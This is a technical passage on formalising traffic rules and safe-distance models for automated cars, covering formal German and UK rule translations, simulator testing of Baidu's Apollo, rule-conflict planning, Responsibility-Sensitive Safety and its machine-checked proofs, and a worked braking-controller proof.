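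| Which vehicles are in the car's lane? | Any that share at least one lane with it, even partly |
| What is a cut-in? | The vehicle straddles two lanes, overlaps the car's lane and points towards it |
| How long does the car have to restore the distance? | 3 s |
| How hard can the vehicle ahead brake? | 10.5 m/s² |
| How hard can the car brake? | 10 m/s² |
| How quickly does the car react? | 0.3 s |

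The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances plus the distance the following car covers while it reacts. With the values in the table, a car following another at 108 km/h needs a gap of 11.1 m, or 32 m if the reaction time is 1 s instead of 0.3 s. At 60 km/h, the same values give 5.7 m, while Regulation 157's rule for lane-keeping systems requires 26.7 m. At the same speed, these readings of "sufficient" differ by a factor of three to five.

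Suppose both cars are doing 108 km/h and the other cuts in ahead, leaving a gap of 8 m. The gap is 3.1 m too short, but the automated car has not yet broken the rule. If it slows evenly to 104.4 km/h over the next three seconds, the gap grows to 9.5 m. Because it is now the slower car, the distance it needs shrinks to 7.9 m, so it meets the rule with 1.6 m to spare. If it stays at 108 km/h, it breaks the rule after three seconds, with a robustness of −3.1 m.

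The formula also permits unintended behavior. During the three seconds, the car can close in on the vehicle that cut in, or even hit it, without breaking this rule, so another rule has to forbid that. A vehicle that wavers on the lane marking, pointing first towards the car's lane and then away, starts a new cut-in each time, which renews the exemption.

The same rule set defines braking as unnecessary if the car decelerates at more than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead in its lane, or if it brakes more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead while still at a safe distance from it. Because the formula refers only to vehicles, a car that brakes hard for a deer breaks the rule as written.

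### Formal traffic codes so far

A proof can show that a safe-distance formula prevents collisions, given a description of how the cars move. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) produced such a proof in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, using the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They started from the Convention's idea that a distance is safe if the cars never touch when both brake as hard as they can. They derived a numerical test from this idea and proved it sound and complete, meaning it accepts exactly the distances at which no collision occurs.

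After such a proof, a reader has to trust only the description of the problem, which in this case assumes that an automated car reacts instantly. If two identical cars are doing 108 km/h, the test accepts a gap of 1 m, which is safe under that assumption. But with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the car behind would travel 9 m before it began to brake. In later work, Rizaldi used the same proof assistant for German overtaking rules, which required defining "overtaking" in terms of lanes, their boundaries and the space that each vehicle occupies.

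Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these vehicles, 62.9% always kept the safe distance, 77.9% obeyed the speed rule, and 94.9% avoided unnecessary braking, but 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The values chosen for the safe-distance formula allow very short gaps, so the low compliance with that rule probably reflects real tailgating more than an overly strict formula. Every vehicle in these recordings obeyed several other rules, such as the ban on U-turns.

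The intersection rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. In recordings from two real intersections, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. That is a poor result, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so counted as obeying the rule. Many of those that did pass one rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it. Maierhofer and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, and assumed that the car has an unobstructed view of the whole intersection.

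Britain's Highway Code is harder to translate because much of it is advice. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned clauses of the code into assertions, which are conditions that a computer checks against a record of the drive. They rephrased each clause as a question about observable behaviour, then wrote the question in logic. A single rule could need five to ten assertions. Some clauses could not be translated. For example, the code advises drivers not to assume that they can simply follow a vehicle ahead that is overtaking, but an outside observer cannot see what a driver assumes.

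Another clause requires the driver to make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. The distance needed depends on how briskly the driver means to overtake, so Harper and colleagues calculated it for three driving styles. They then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph, with an oncoming car at different distances:

| Distance to the oncoming car at the start | What happened | Relaxed style assumed | Medium style assumed | Aggressive style assumed |
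|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.4 m | Safe pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58.3 m | Cars came within 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 35.6 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The simulated car followed the same path every time, in roughly the medium style. An examiner who wrongly assumed the aggressive style would have approved a near miss, and one who wrongly assumed the relaxed style would have failed a safe pass.

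Formal rules can also guide a search for failures. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic. They ran Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator and used the result of each run to generate new traffic situations, aiming to find as many different ways of breaking each law as possible. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the test cases caused accidents. In one case, the car reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Natural Adversaries* that the project's rules also cover Singapore. They reused the rules to test whether ordinary roadside objects such as bins could lead Apollo to break the law.

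The translation determines what counts as a violation in these tests. The Chinese regulation allows vehicles that have crossed the stop line to continue when the light is yellow, but the formula turns this permission into a duty by requiring a car at the line to be moving within two time steps. Another part of the formula requires a car within 3.5 units (presumably metres) of the line to stop within three time steps. Taken literally, this applies to a car 3 m from the line at 50 km/h, which could only stop in the middle of the junction. The German version avoids this problem by requiring a car to stop at a yellow light only if it can do so before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s², which takes about 24 m from 50 km/h.

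A language model can draft such formulas from the text of a law, and a program can immediately check that a draft is grammatical. But that check would not catch a draft that turns a permission into a duty. A model also could not work out the three seconds allowed after a cut-in, because the law contains no figure from which to derive them. Harper and colleagues concluded that manual review was the only practical way to check a translation, even one written by people. Recorded traffic can help, though, because if nearly every ordinary driver in it violates a formula, a mistranslation is a likely cause.

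Two projects from 2026 extend the formal language to describe more of the road. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, by Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), adds operators for front, back, left and right, and names for individual vehicles. An engineer can then write "the other car is always directly in front of ours" without defining "in front" separately. However, the logic uses a simplified motorway, in which vehicles move between the cells of a grid.

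*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks rules against predicted futures. Of the two rules formalised so far, one identifies the vehicles in front and the other requires the car to be more than two seconds from a collision with them. In the paper's example, a car doing 5 m/s comes to a fork, with another vehicle 5.5 m ahead on each branch. The vehicle on the left is also doing 5 m/s, so the gap stays the same and that branch passes. The vehicle on the right is doing 2 m/s, so the gap would close in 1.8 s and that branch fails.

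Each check takes 23 to 61 microseconds, fast enough to repeat many times during a drive. But the method assumes that each surrounding vehicle keeps its current acceleration. If the vehicle on the left brakes, the earlier approval of that branch is no longer valid.

### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. Suppose that a cyclist is doing 15 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit and a solid centre line that drivers must not cross. The lane is 3.3 m wide, and the cyclist takes up the first metre from the kerb. The car is 1.8 m wide and has to leave 1.5 m when it passes a cyclist. It should also avoid holding up traffic. If nothing is coming the other way, it has three main options, none of which causes a collision:

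| Manoeuvre | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Speed below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 35 km/h |
| Pass within the lane | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pass across the line | 0 | 1 m | 0 |

An engineer could write an exception into the solid-line rule for slow cyclists, but broken-down vehicles, fallen trees and combinations of these would need exceptions too. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every conflict in advance. The alternative is minimum-violation planning, in which the car chooses the manoeuvre that breaks the rules least, given the rules' priorities.

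The most common way to set priorities is to give each rule a weight and add up the violations. If clearance and the line have equal weights, passing within the lane, passing across the line and every path in between all get the same total. A slight change in either weight moves the car all the way to one side. The engineer also has to decide how many kilometres per hour of speed to give up for a metre of clearance. Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights vary greatly between situations.

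Lexicographic ordering avoids this trade. The planner compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. With the order "no collision, clearance, solid line, progress", the car stays behind the cyclist until the solid line ends. If progress ranks above the solid line, the car crosses the line to pass. If a vehicle is approaching and crossing would cause a collision, the top rule excludes crossing and the car waits. But if both the solid line and progress rank above clearance, the car passes the cyclist with only half a metre between them. The cyclist's safety therefore depends on the ranking, which logic alone cannot determine.

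Halder and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single number so that standard optimisation software can handle it. They round each violation to one of several levels and write the levels as binary digits, with the most important rule first. With two digits for each rule and the order "collision, clearance, progress, line", crossing the line might become 00 00 00 10 (2), staying behind 00 00 10 00 (8), and squeezing past 00 10 00 00 (32). The planner chooses the option with the smallest number, which here is crossing the line. Rounding also makes very small differences count as ties. Without it, the planner would accept any delay to gain a millimetre of clearance.

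A rulebook is more flexible because it can rank two rules equally or leave them unranked relative to each other. Leaving rules unranked is sensible when people disagree about priorities, but it can leave the choice between two actions unresolved. If the clearance rule and the solid-line rule are unranked, for example, the rulebook does not determine whether the car should squeeze past the cyclist or cross the line, and the planner needs another way to decide.

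### Lawful driving and safe driving

Safe driving can break a rule. Nearly two-thirds of the vehicles in the motorway recordings broke at least one formal rule within a few seconds, and presumably very few of them were about to crash. Crossing a solid line on an otherwise empty road may well be the safest way to pass a cyclist.

Lawful driving can also cause harm. A car driving at 50 km/h past a person at the kerb can satisfy all five German intersection rules, since none of them mentions pedestrians. In Koopman and Widen's robotaxi example, the automated car relied on another driver to obey a lane marking, but it could have avoided the crash by waiting. A car that followed the literal rule against hard braking could hit a deer in its path.

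Breaches of traffic rules contribute to many crashes. German statistics for 2019, cited by Maierhofer and colleagues, attribute 17.6% of car accidents to priority mistakes, 16.1% to following too closely and 10.8% to inappropriate speed. A further 18.9% involved turning, reversing, joining traffic and similar manoeuvres. Together these make up about 63% of accidents, and the formal rules address a good part of them. An automated car that obeys the rules is also easier for other drivers to predict. Sun and colleagues call existing traffic laws the gold standard for road safety until someone designs new ones for automated vehicles.

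Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) argued in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car proved always to satisfy the traffic rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. This argument is less convincing because the formulas do not capture the whole of the law. General duties lose the most content when they are formalised. German law, for example, has a duty not to endanger others, which the intersection rules reduce to conditions on two vehicles whose paths cross. The car must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more, and must leave gaps of 1 s and 0.5 s between their turns in the shared space. The legal duty also protects pedestrians, so a car can satisfy every formula in the set and still break the law by endangering one.

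## A safe-distance model built on responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from a single general duty, the duty of care in tort law, rather than translating a traffic code rule by rule. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published RSS in 2017 at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, partly because they thought no realistic amount of test driving could show a car to be safe enough.

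No driver can prepare for everything that other people might do. Careful drivers therefore make assumptions, for example that the car ahead may brake hard but will not stop dead. RSS turns such assumptions into numbers, which determine how a car must drive to be safe while the assumptions hold. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
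3. Don't insist on the right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The team wanted the formal version to be sound, useful, and efficiently verifiable. A sound version agrees with how people interpret the duty of care. A useful one lets a car keep up with traffic. A rule that allowed a lane change only if no other driver had to adjust would be careful, but a car following it would block the road. An efficiently verifiable version lets engineers prove that a car obeys it. Such a proof would be impractical if an innocent-looking action could lead much later to a crash for which the car was to blame, because engineers would have to trace every possible future.

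### The minimum following distance

The rear driver is not always responsible for a collision with the car in front. If two cars are crawling up a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front driver. The basic version of RSS therefore assumes that nobody drives backwards, and then calculates how large a gap the rear car needs.

The calculation uses the worst case that the assumptions allow. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and happens to be accelerating during that time. It then brakes only gently. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b the least braking it will apply, and B the greatest braking of the front car. Three distances matter:

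- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it covers a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b.
- The front car covers v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference, so the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster and pulling away.

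Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, the greatest acceleration is 3 m/s², the least braking is 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 m while responding and 66.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m, so the minimum distance is 62.6 m. In the worst case, the gap closes as follows:

| Time | Rear car | Front car | Gap |
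|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s, starts to accelerate | 20 m/s, starts to brake | 62.6 m |
| 1 s | 23 m/s, starts to brake | 12 m/s | 57.1 m |
| 2.5 s | 17 m/s | Stopped | 36.1 m |
| 6.75 s | Stopped | Stopped | 0 m |

The formula checks the gap only at the start and at the end, which is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. In the worst case, the front car brakes harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. This argument needs B to be larger than b, an assumption that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes as crucial to the proof.

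Hasuo interprets b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If the car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its own braking distance falls to 44.1 m and the minimum gap to 40.6 m. The car can then follow more closely, but it has to brake harder whenever the gap becomes too short.

### From a safe gap to a safe drive

RSS calls a situation dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, even if nobody is about to crash. The rear car then owes a proper response:

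- For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a.
- After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again.
- If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

The front car may drive as it likes, provided that it doesn't brake harder than B.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front. They show that the car gets from one safe moment to the next without a collision, however long the drive is.

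The induction begins when the car first sets off. It has not yet hit anyone from behind, and it may not start while the situation is dangerous. Take any later moment at which the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe for the rest of the drive, there is no crash, because the gap has to become dangerous before it can close. Otherwise, it first becomes dangerous at some moment. The gap was safe until then, so the worst-case calculation applies, and the car has room to stop even if the front car brakes at B. While the car responds, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe. The drive has then reached another safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

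This meets the third aim because the car only has to compare the current gap with the distance the formula gives. It does not have to predict what the driver ahead will do.

### One pair of cars at a time

The proper response to one nearby vehicle could in principle conflict with the proper response to another. RSS avoids this by treating each pair of cars separately and applying the lowest resulting limit on acceleration. Suppose the car ahead is too close, so the automated car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, while a car merging from the side only requires it not to speed up. The upper limits on its acceleration are then −4 and 0 m/s², and applying the −4 limit satisfies both. With 20 vehicles nearby, the car needs 20 short calculations.

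This works because the definitions never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule requiring a car to accelerate a little whenever another approaches quickly from behind. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation, and the proof by induction on pairs would no longer work.

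### Sideways movement, junctions and hidden road users

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often level with each other, which is safe as long as the sideways gap is large enough. The calculation for this gap resembles the one for following distance. In the assumed case, both cars steer towards each other during the response time and then stop their sideways movement. A small margin must remain between them because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

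For example, assume a response time of 1 s, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm. Two cars driving straight then need 35 cm between them. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.13 m.

The proper response depends on how the situation became dangerous. A car that closes in from behind must brake, and a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting. A driver who swerves into the lane just in front of an automated car is therefore responsible for a resulting crash. But under the fifth rule, the automated car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without failing to respond properly to someone else.

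At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other road, so traffic with priority can drive normally. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still avoid hitting a vehicle stuck in the junction if there is room to brake.

Hidden traffic requires further assumptions. If a building blocks the view at a junction, a car that had to allow for hidden vehicles approaching at any speed could never pull out. RSS lets the car assume a speed limit for hidden traffic and requires it to approach slowly enough to be safe from anything within that limit. A similar problem arises when a car follows another at 30 m/s, because a stationary vehicle may be hidden in front of the leading car. Even braking at 10 m/s², the following car would need 45 m to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets it assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a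 safe distance. If that driver instead swerves at the last moment, the automated car may hit the stationary vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is then clearly responsible.

The model treats pedestrians in the same way, with different parameters. On a residential street they have priority. The model assumes that a person standing in the road might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, travelling 50 cm in total. The car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, although its parameters give about 5 m.

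On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out while the car still has a safe stopping distance, it must brake. If the person steps out later and is hit, the car is not responsible under RSS. RSS therefore leaves the same gap as the stopping rule did for the pedestrian at the kerb.

### What the proofs cover

Under the car-following theorem, a car that responds properly never hits the car ahead, provided that several assumptions hold. The front car must not reverse or brake harder than *B*. The rear car must respond within *ρ*, keep its acceleration within *a* until it does, and have enough grip to brake at *b*. It must also measure the gap and both speeds correctly. Under a separate theorem, there are no collisions if everyone on the road follows the RSS rules, including people who cannot see each other. Shalev-Shwartz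 and colleagues call this "utopia".

No theorem shows that RSS captures the duty of care. Hasuo separates the proof that a response avoids collisions from the argument that it is responsible, and notes that this argument can only be informal because the five rules are not mathematical statements. Lawyers and the public therefore have to judge whether RSS meets its first aim of soundness.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff checked the collision proof with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*. They found that the theorem is true but the original proof contained errors. One step relied on the assumption that two braking cars cannot have collided during an interval if the front car is ahead at the start and end. But the rear car could have caught up and then dropped back by braking harder.

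They repaired the proof by tracking a stronger condition throughout the drive, namely that the gap must exceed the difference between the two cars' braking distances, with no allowance for response time. In the example at 20 m/s, that difference is 50 − 25 = 25 m at first. It rises to 57.1 m by the time the rear car starts to brake, which is exactly the gap that remains in the worst case if the cars start at the safe distance. The argument took about 700 lines of Isabelle code.

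Crisafulli and colleagues also extended the result to any number of cars in a lane, which took only about 100 more lines. Sideways movement was the hardest case, with 64 combinations to check, because a car can drift in either direction but the following model allows only forward motion. They also proved that a shorter following distance is safe if the formula uses the car's actual acceleration instead of the maximum possible. At a steady 20 m/s, the minimum distance falls from 62.6 m to 45 m. The car may then accelerate only if the gap is large enough for that acceleration, so it can adjust its speed smoothly instead of alternating between free driving and braking.

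Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the same following rule with a different program, KeYmaera X, which is designed for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They also considered cars that approach head-on in one lane, where both must brake. If each brakes at 4 m/s² and the other values stay the same, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s need about 175 m between them. Because two independent teams have now proved the following rule with different programs, an error in its mathematics is very unlikely. However, both proofs assume that cars carry out every braking command exactly.

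Each RSS rule covers one kind of situation, and Hasuo warns that there are a huge number of them. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) adds an algorithm that derives the conditions a car needs for a safety proof at an intersection. In tests, a condition found this way was safe without being overly cautious. Some other extensions shorten the distance a car needs by letting it swerve as well as brake, and others tolerate some measurement errors. Hasuo argues that the effort is worthwhile because rules never need to be proved again, so the collection can only grow.

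### Choosing the numbers

The proof works for any values of the parameters, as long as B is larger than b. But the values determine how often the assumptions will be false on a real road, and how well the car can keep up with traffic. The table changes the earlier example in different ways. The last column shows how many cars 4.5 m long could pass along a lane each hour if every one kept exactly the minimum gap:

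| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 62.6 m | 3.1 s | 1,070 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 40.6 m | 2.0 s | 1,600 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 43.2 m | 2.2 s | 1,510 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | 3.4 s | 1,000 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m | 4.4 s | 780 |
| Example values quoted by Hasuo (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4, B = 8) | 34.1 m | 1.7 s | 1,860 |

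If the model assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would be almost impossible to contradict, but the lane would carry fewer than half as many cars as with Hasuo's values. Even the original 62.6 m is a long gap at 72 km/h. Other drivers would probably move into it, and the automated car would have to slow down each time to restore it. At 108 km/h, the same assumptions give 111 m, ten times the distance in the formal German motorway rule, mainly because that rule is based on the car braking at 10 m/s².

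Overly optimistic assumptions can lead to a crash without invalidating the proof. Suppose an engineer sets B to 5 m/s² instead of 8, which reduces the minimum gap to 47.6 m. In the worst case, if the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes only as hard as the rule requires, they collide at about 39 km/h. RSS does not count this as a failure of the automated car, because the driver in front braked harder than the model treats as reasonable.

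For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads. Mobileye still takes this position when describing its safety methods. The company aims for zero failures in driving decisions and, separately, for as few perception errors as possible. It can aim for zero because RSS defines what counts as a bad decision. Whether zero failures also means few crashes depends on how realistic the values are.

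The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists a minimum set of assumptions that safety models such as RSS must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The assumptions cover several traffic situations and include how hard other road users might brake. The standard does not specify values for them. A companion document, IEEE (2024) 3321, gives guidance on choosing and checking the values, but IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

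The 2022 standard is still the base version, but an amendment, 2846a, now covers more situations and more types of road user. IEEE lists the amendment as an approved draft dated 2025. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) gives May 2026 as the amendment's publication date and says a formal edition would follow in the summer. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye.

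### RSS on the road

Mobileye bases the driving decisions of its automated system on RSS, and that system also drives Volkswagen's electric van, the ID. Buzz. In 2025, Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reported that Uber planned to use the van in Los Angeles from 2026 and Lyft planned a service with Mobileye's technology in Dallas. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) cited German government data showing that its system accounted for more than 60% of the country's valid permits for testing level 4 vehicles, which drive without human supervision within their operational design domain.

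These figures show that RSS has moved well beyond theory, but they don't measure how safely the cars drive. In May, Mobileye (2026) announced a favourable audit by the certification body TÜV SÜD, which had assessed the company's safety management system, meaning how it organises its safety work. The audit did not measure how safely the cars drive or whether the RSS assumptions hold in traffic.

Other developers can use RSS without buying Mobileye's system. Hasuo mentions a software library of RSS rules that works with simulators for Baidu's Apollo, and suggests using the margin by which a car meets the safe distance as a safety score. The proof does not establish how well such scores predict crashes, which is an empirical question.

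### The dispute over what RSS proves

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher David Manheim used RSS to argue that mathematical guarantees can be useful in the physical world. The post combined three layers: software proved free of certain bugs, sensors with known failure rates, and driving decisions that obey RSS. The original version claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

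A critic replied that this was plainly false because the road might be too slippery for the expected braking, the software might misread the road's layout, or an obstruction might force the car off the marked lanes. The critic also said that RSS ignored pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the paper discusses both pedestrians and unmarked roads. The critic then objected that the paper treats pedestrians as if they followed RSS, which real pedestrians do not.

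Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. Another reader suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that depends on stated assumptions, and Manheim added it to the title.

The correction matters because a car that follows RSS can still be in a crash, as the boxed-in car shows. But the corrected claim is still too strong if "sensors" means the instruments that measure distance and speed. In the example with a 62.6 m gap, suppose the automated rear car is on a slippery stretch and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on a dry patch and brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 59 km/h. Every distance measurement was correct and the front driver did nothing wrong, so most people would say that the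 automated car caused the crash. RSS can allow for ice by using a smaller value of b, but this requires information about how slippery the road is. Manheim reasonably regarded braking as a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, but the safety claim then depends on that analysis as much as on the proof.

The critic and Manheim were each partly right about pedestrians. RSS has rules for pedestrians, but its guarantee holds only if they behave as the model assumes. The critic thought that a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly near people. Manheim answered that pedestrians have priority on residential streets and that the car must stay outside the 50 cm circle. The circle is small because the model assumes that a person who starts to move will begin to stop half a second later. A distracted person who keeps walking at 1 m/s covers 3 m in three seconds. The circle alone would not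 prevent a car from passing a metre from that person at 50 km/h.

They also still disagreed about whether it is enough to prove that a car does not cause accidents. Manheim held that no car can prevent every accident, so safety among many road users means each one following rules that minimise foreseeable dangers. The critic cared about outcomes and found the word "causing" confusing. Another reader asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier, and suspected that a company might like RSS partly because it shifts liability to others.

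RSS uses "cause" in an unusual sense. It holds anyone who fails to respond properly responsible for the crash, without examining whether a proper response would have prevented it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) criticises RSS for leaving out causation, which legal responsibility often requires. The paper instead measures how much one road user's action reduces another's collision-free options, compared with a normal action in the same situation. If a normal lane change would leave the driver behind with 100 units of safe options and the actual one leaves 40, the score is 0.6. The method still needs a definition of a normal action, which George and colleagues suggest RSS could supply.

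The participants also disagreed about engineering. Most automated cars use neural networks, and it is very hard to prove anything about how these networks behave. Manheim proposed placing a simple, verified program between the network and the controls to block any action that breaks the RSS rules. One reader doubted this could work and expected the program either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim thought the problem was difficult but solvable, since most of the rules only require the program to limit the car's speed.

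## Proving a property on a model and enforcing it on the road

The RSS proofs apply to idealised cars that carry out every command exactly. A real car runs a large body of software, often including neural networks, and nobody has proved that all of it follows the rules. To rely on the proofs, engineers have to connect them to this software. They can compare its behaviour with the model in the proof, or check each manoeuvre before the car carries it out.

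### A braking controller and its proof

Driving software makes a decision every fraction of a second, and the car moves continuously in between. A hybrid program describes both the decisions and the motion. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, build hybrid programs from a few elements:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | Set x to 5 |
| x := * | Set x to any value at all |
| ?Q | Carry on only if Q is true |
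| α ; β | Do α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Do either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times |
| {x′ = v & Q} | Let x change at the rate v for as long as Q is true |

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for claims about such programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α, which suits safety properties. ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run, which suits claims that the car can reach a goal.

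Fulton and Platzer's example is a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. In slightly simplified form, the program is

( ( (?G ; a := A) ∪ a := −B ) ; t := 0 ; {D′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0, t ≤ T} )*

In each round, the controller either brakes or, if the condition G holds, accelerates. The car then moves for at most T seconds. G requires that the car could still stop in time after accelerating for the whole of T:

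(v + AT)² ≤ 2B(D − vT − ½AT²).

The safety claim is that D never falls below zero. The program can repeat any number of times, so nobody can check every run separately. The proof uses an invariant instead, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. Here the invariant is

v² ≤ 2BD,

or in words, the speed squared is at most twice the braking rate times the remaining distance. This means that the car can still stop before the obstacle. The proof follows the quantity 2BD − v², which must not become negative:

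1. The car starts in a state where the invariant holds.
2. While the car brakes, D shrinks at the rate v, so 2BD falls at the rate 2Bv. The speed falls at the rate B, so v² also falls at the rate 2Bv. The two changes cancel, and 2BD − v² stays the same.
3. While the car accelerates, 2BD − v² shrinks, so it is smallest at the end of the step. G guarantees that it is still not negative after the longest possible step.
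4. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies that D is never negative either.

Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and decides every half-second. It starts 40 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and accelerates whenever G allows:

| Time | Speed | Distance left | Stopping distance after another 0.5 s of acceleration | Distance left by then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
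| 0 s | 10 m/s | 40.0 m | 10.1 m | 34.8 m | May accelerate |
| 0.5 s | 11 m/s | 34.8 m | 12.0 m | 29.0 m | May accelerate |
| 1.0 s | 12 m/s | 29.0 m | 14.1 m | 22.8 m | May accelerate |
| 1.5 s | 13 m/s | 22.8 m | 16.3 m | 16.0 m | Must brake |

If the car keeps braking from then on, it stops 8.7 m before the obstacle.

Fulton and Platzer's full version adds an unknown disturbance of limited size, which could represent a slope or the wind. If it can push the car forward at up to 1 m/s², only 5 of the 6 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, which increases the braking distance at 50 km/h from 16.1 m to 19.3 m. The proof has to cover every disturbance within the limits, including unlikely ones. Fulton and Platzer point out that an event with a probability of 5% may still happen during a long drive.

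KeYmaera X, the program that Strauss and Mitsch used for RSS, checks proofs in this logic. No algorithm can settle every such claim, so a person usually has to supply the main ideas, such as the invariant, while the program does much of the algebra. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could reduce this work, but someone would still have to choose the right model and claim, because a proof checker accepts any correct proof, even one about the wrong model.

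Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns that subtle modelling errors can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe. In the braking example, an engineer might reason that the obstacle is solid and add the condition D ≥ 0 to the car's motion. The model then has no runs in which the car goes past the obstacle, so even a controller that always accelerates satisfies the safety claim. Trying to prove that the car can also stop would expose the mistake.

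### From two cars to a motorway

In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved a much larger result, that no two cars ever collide in their model of a straight motorway. The model allows any number of lanes and cars, and cars can join, leave and change lanes. Every car runs adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the car ahead.

They started with two cars in one lane. The leader may accelerate or brake freely within physical limits. The follower may always brake, but may do anything else only if, in the worst case, the gap would still be large enough after one more reaction time. Rearranging their formula for this gap gives exactly the RSS following distance, which Mobileye published six years later. With the example values used earlier for two cars at 20 m/s, both give 62.6 m. The invariant needs a smaller gap, equal to the difference between the two braking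 distances. Crisafulli and colleagues used the same condition to repair the RSS proof.

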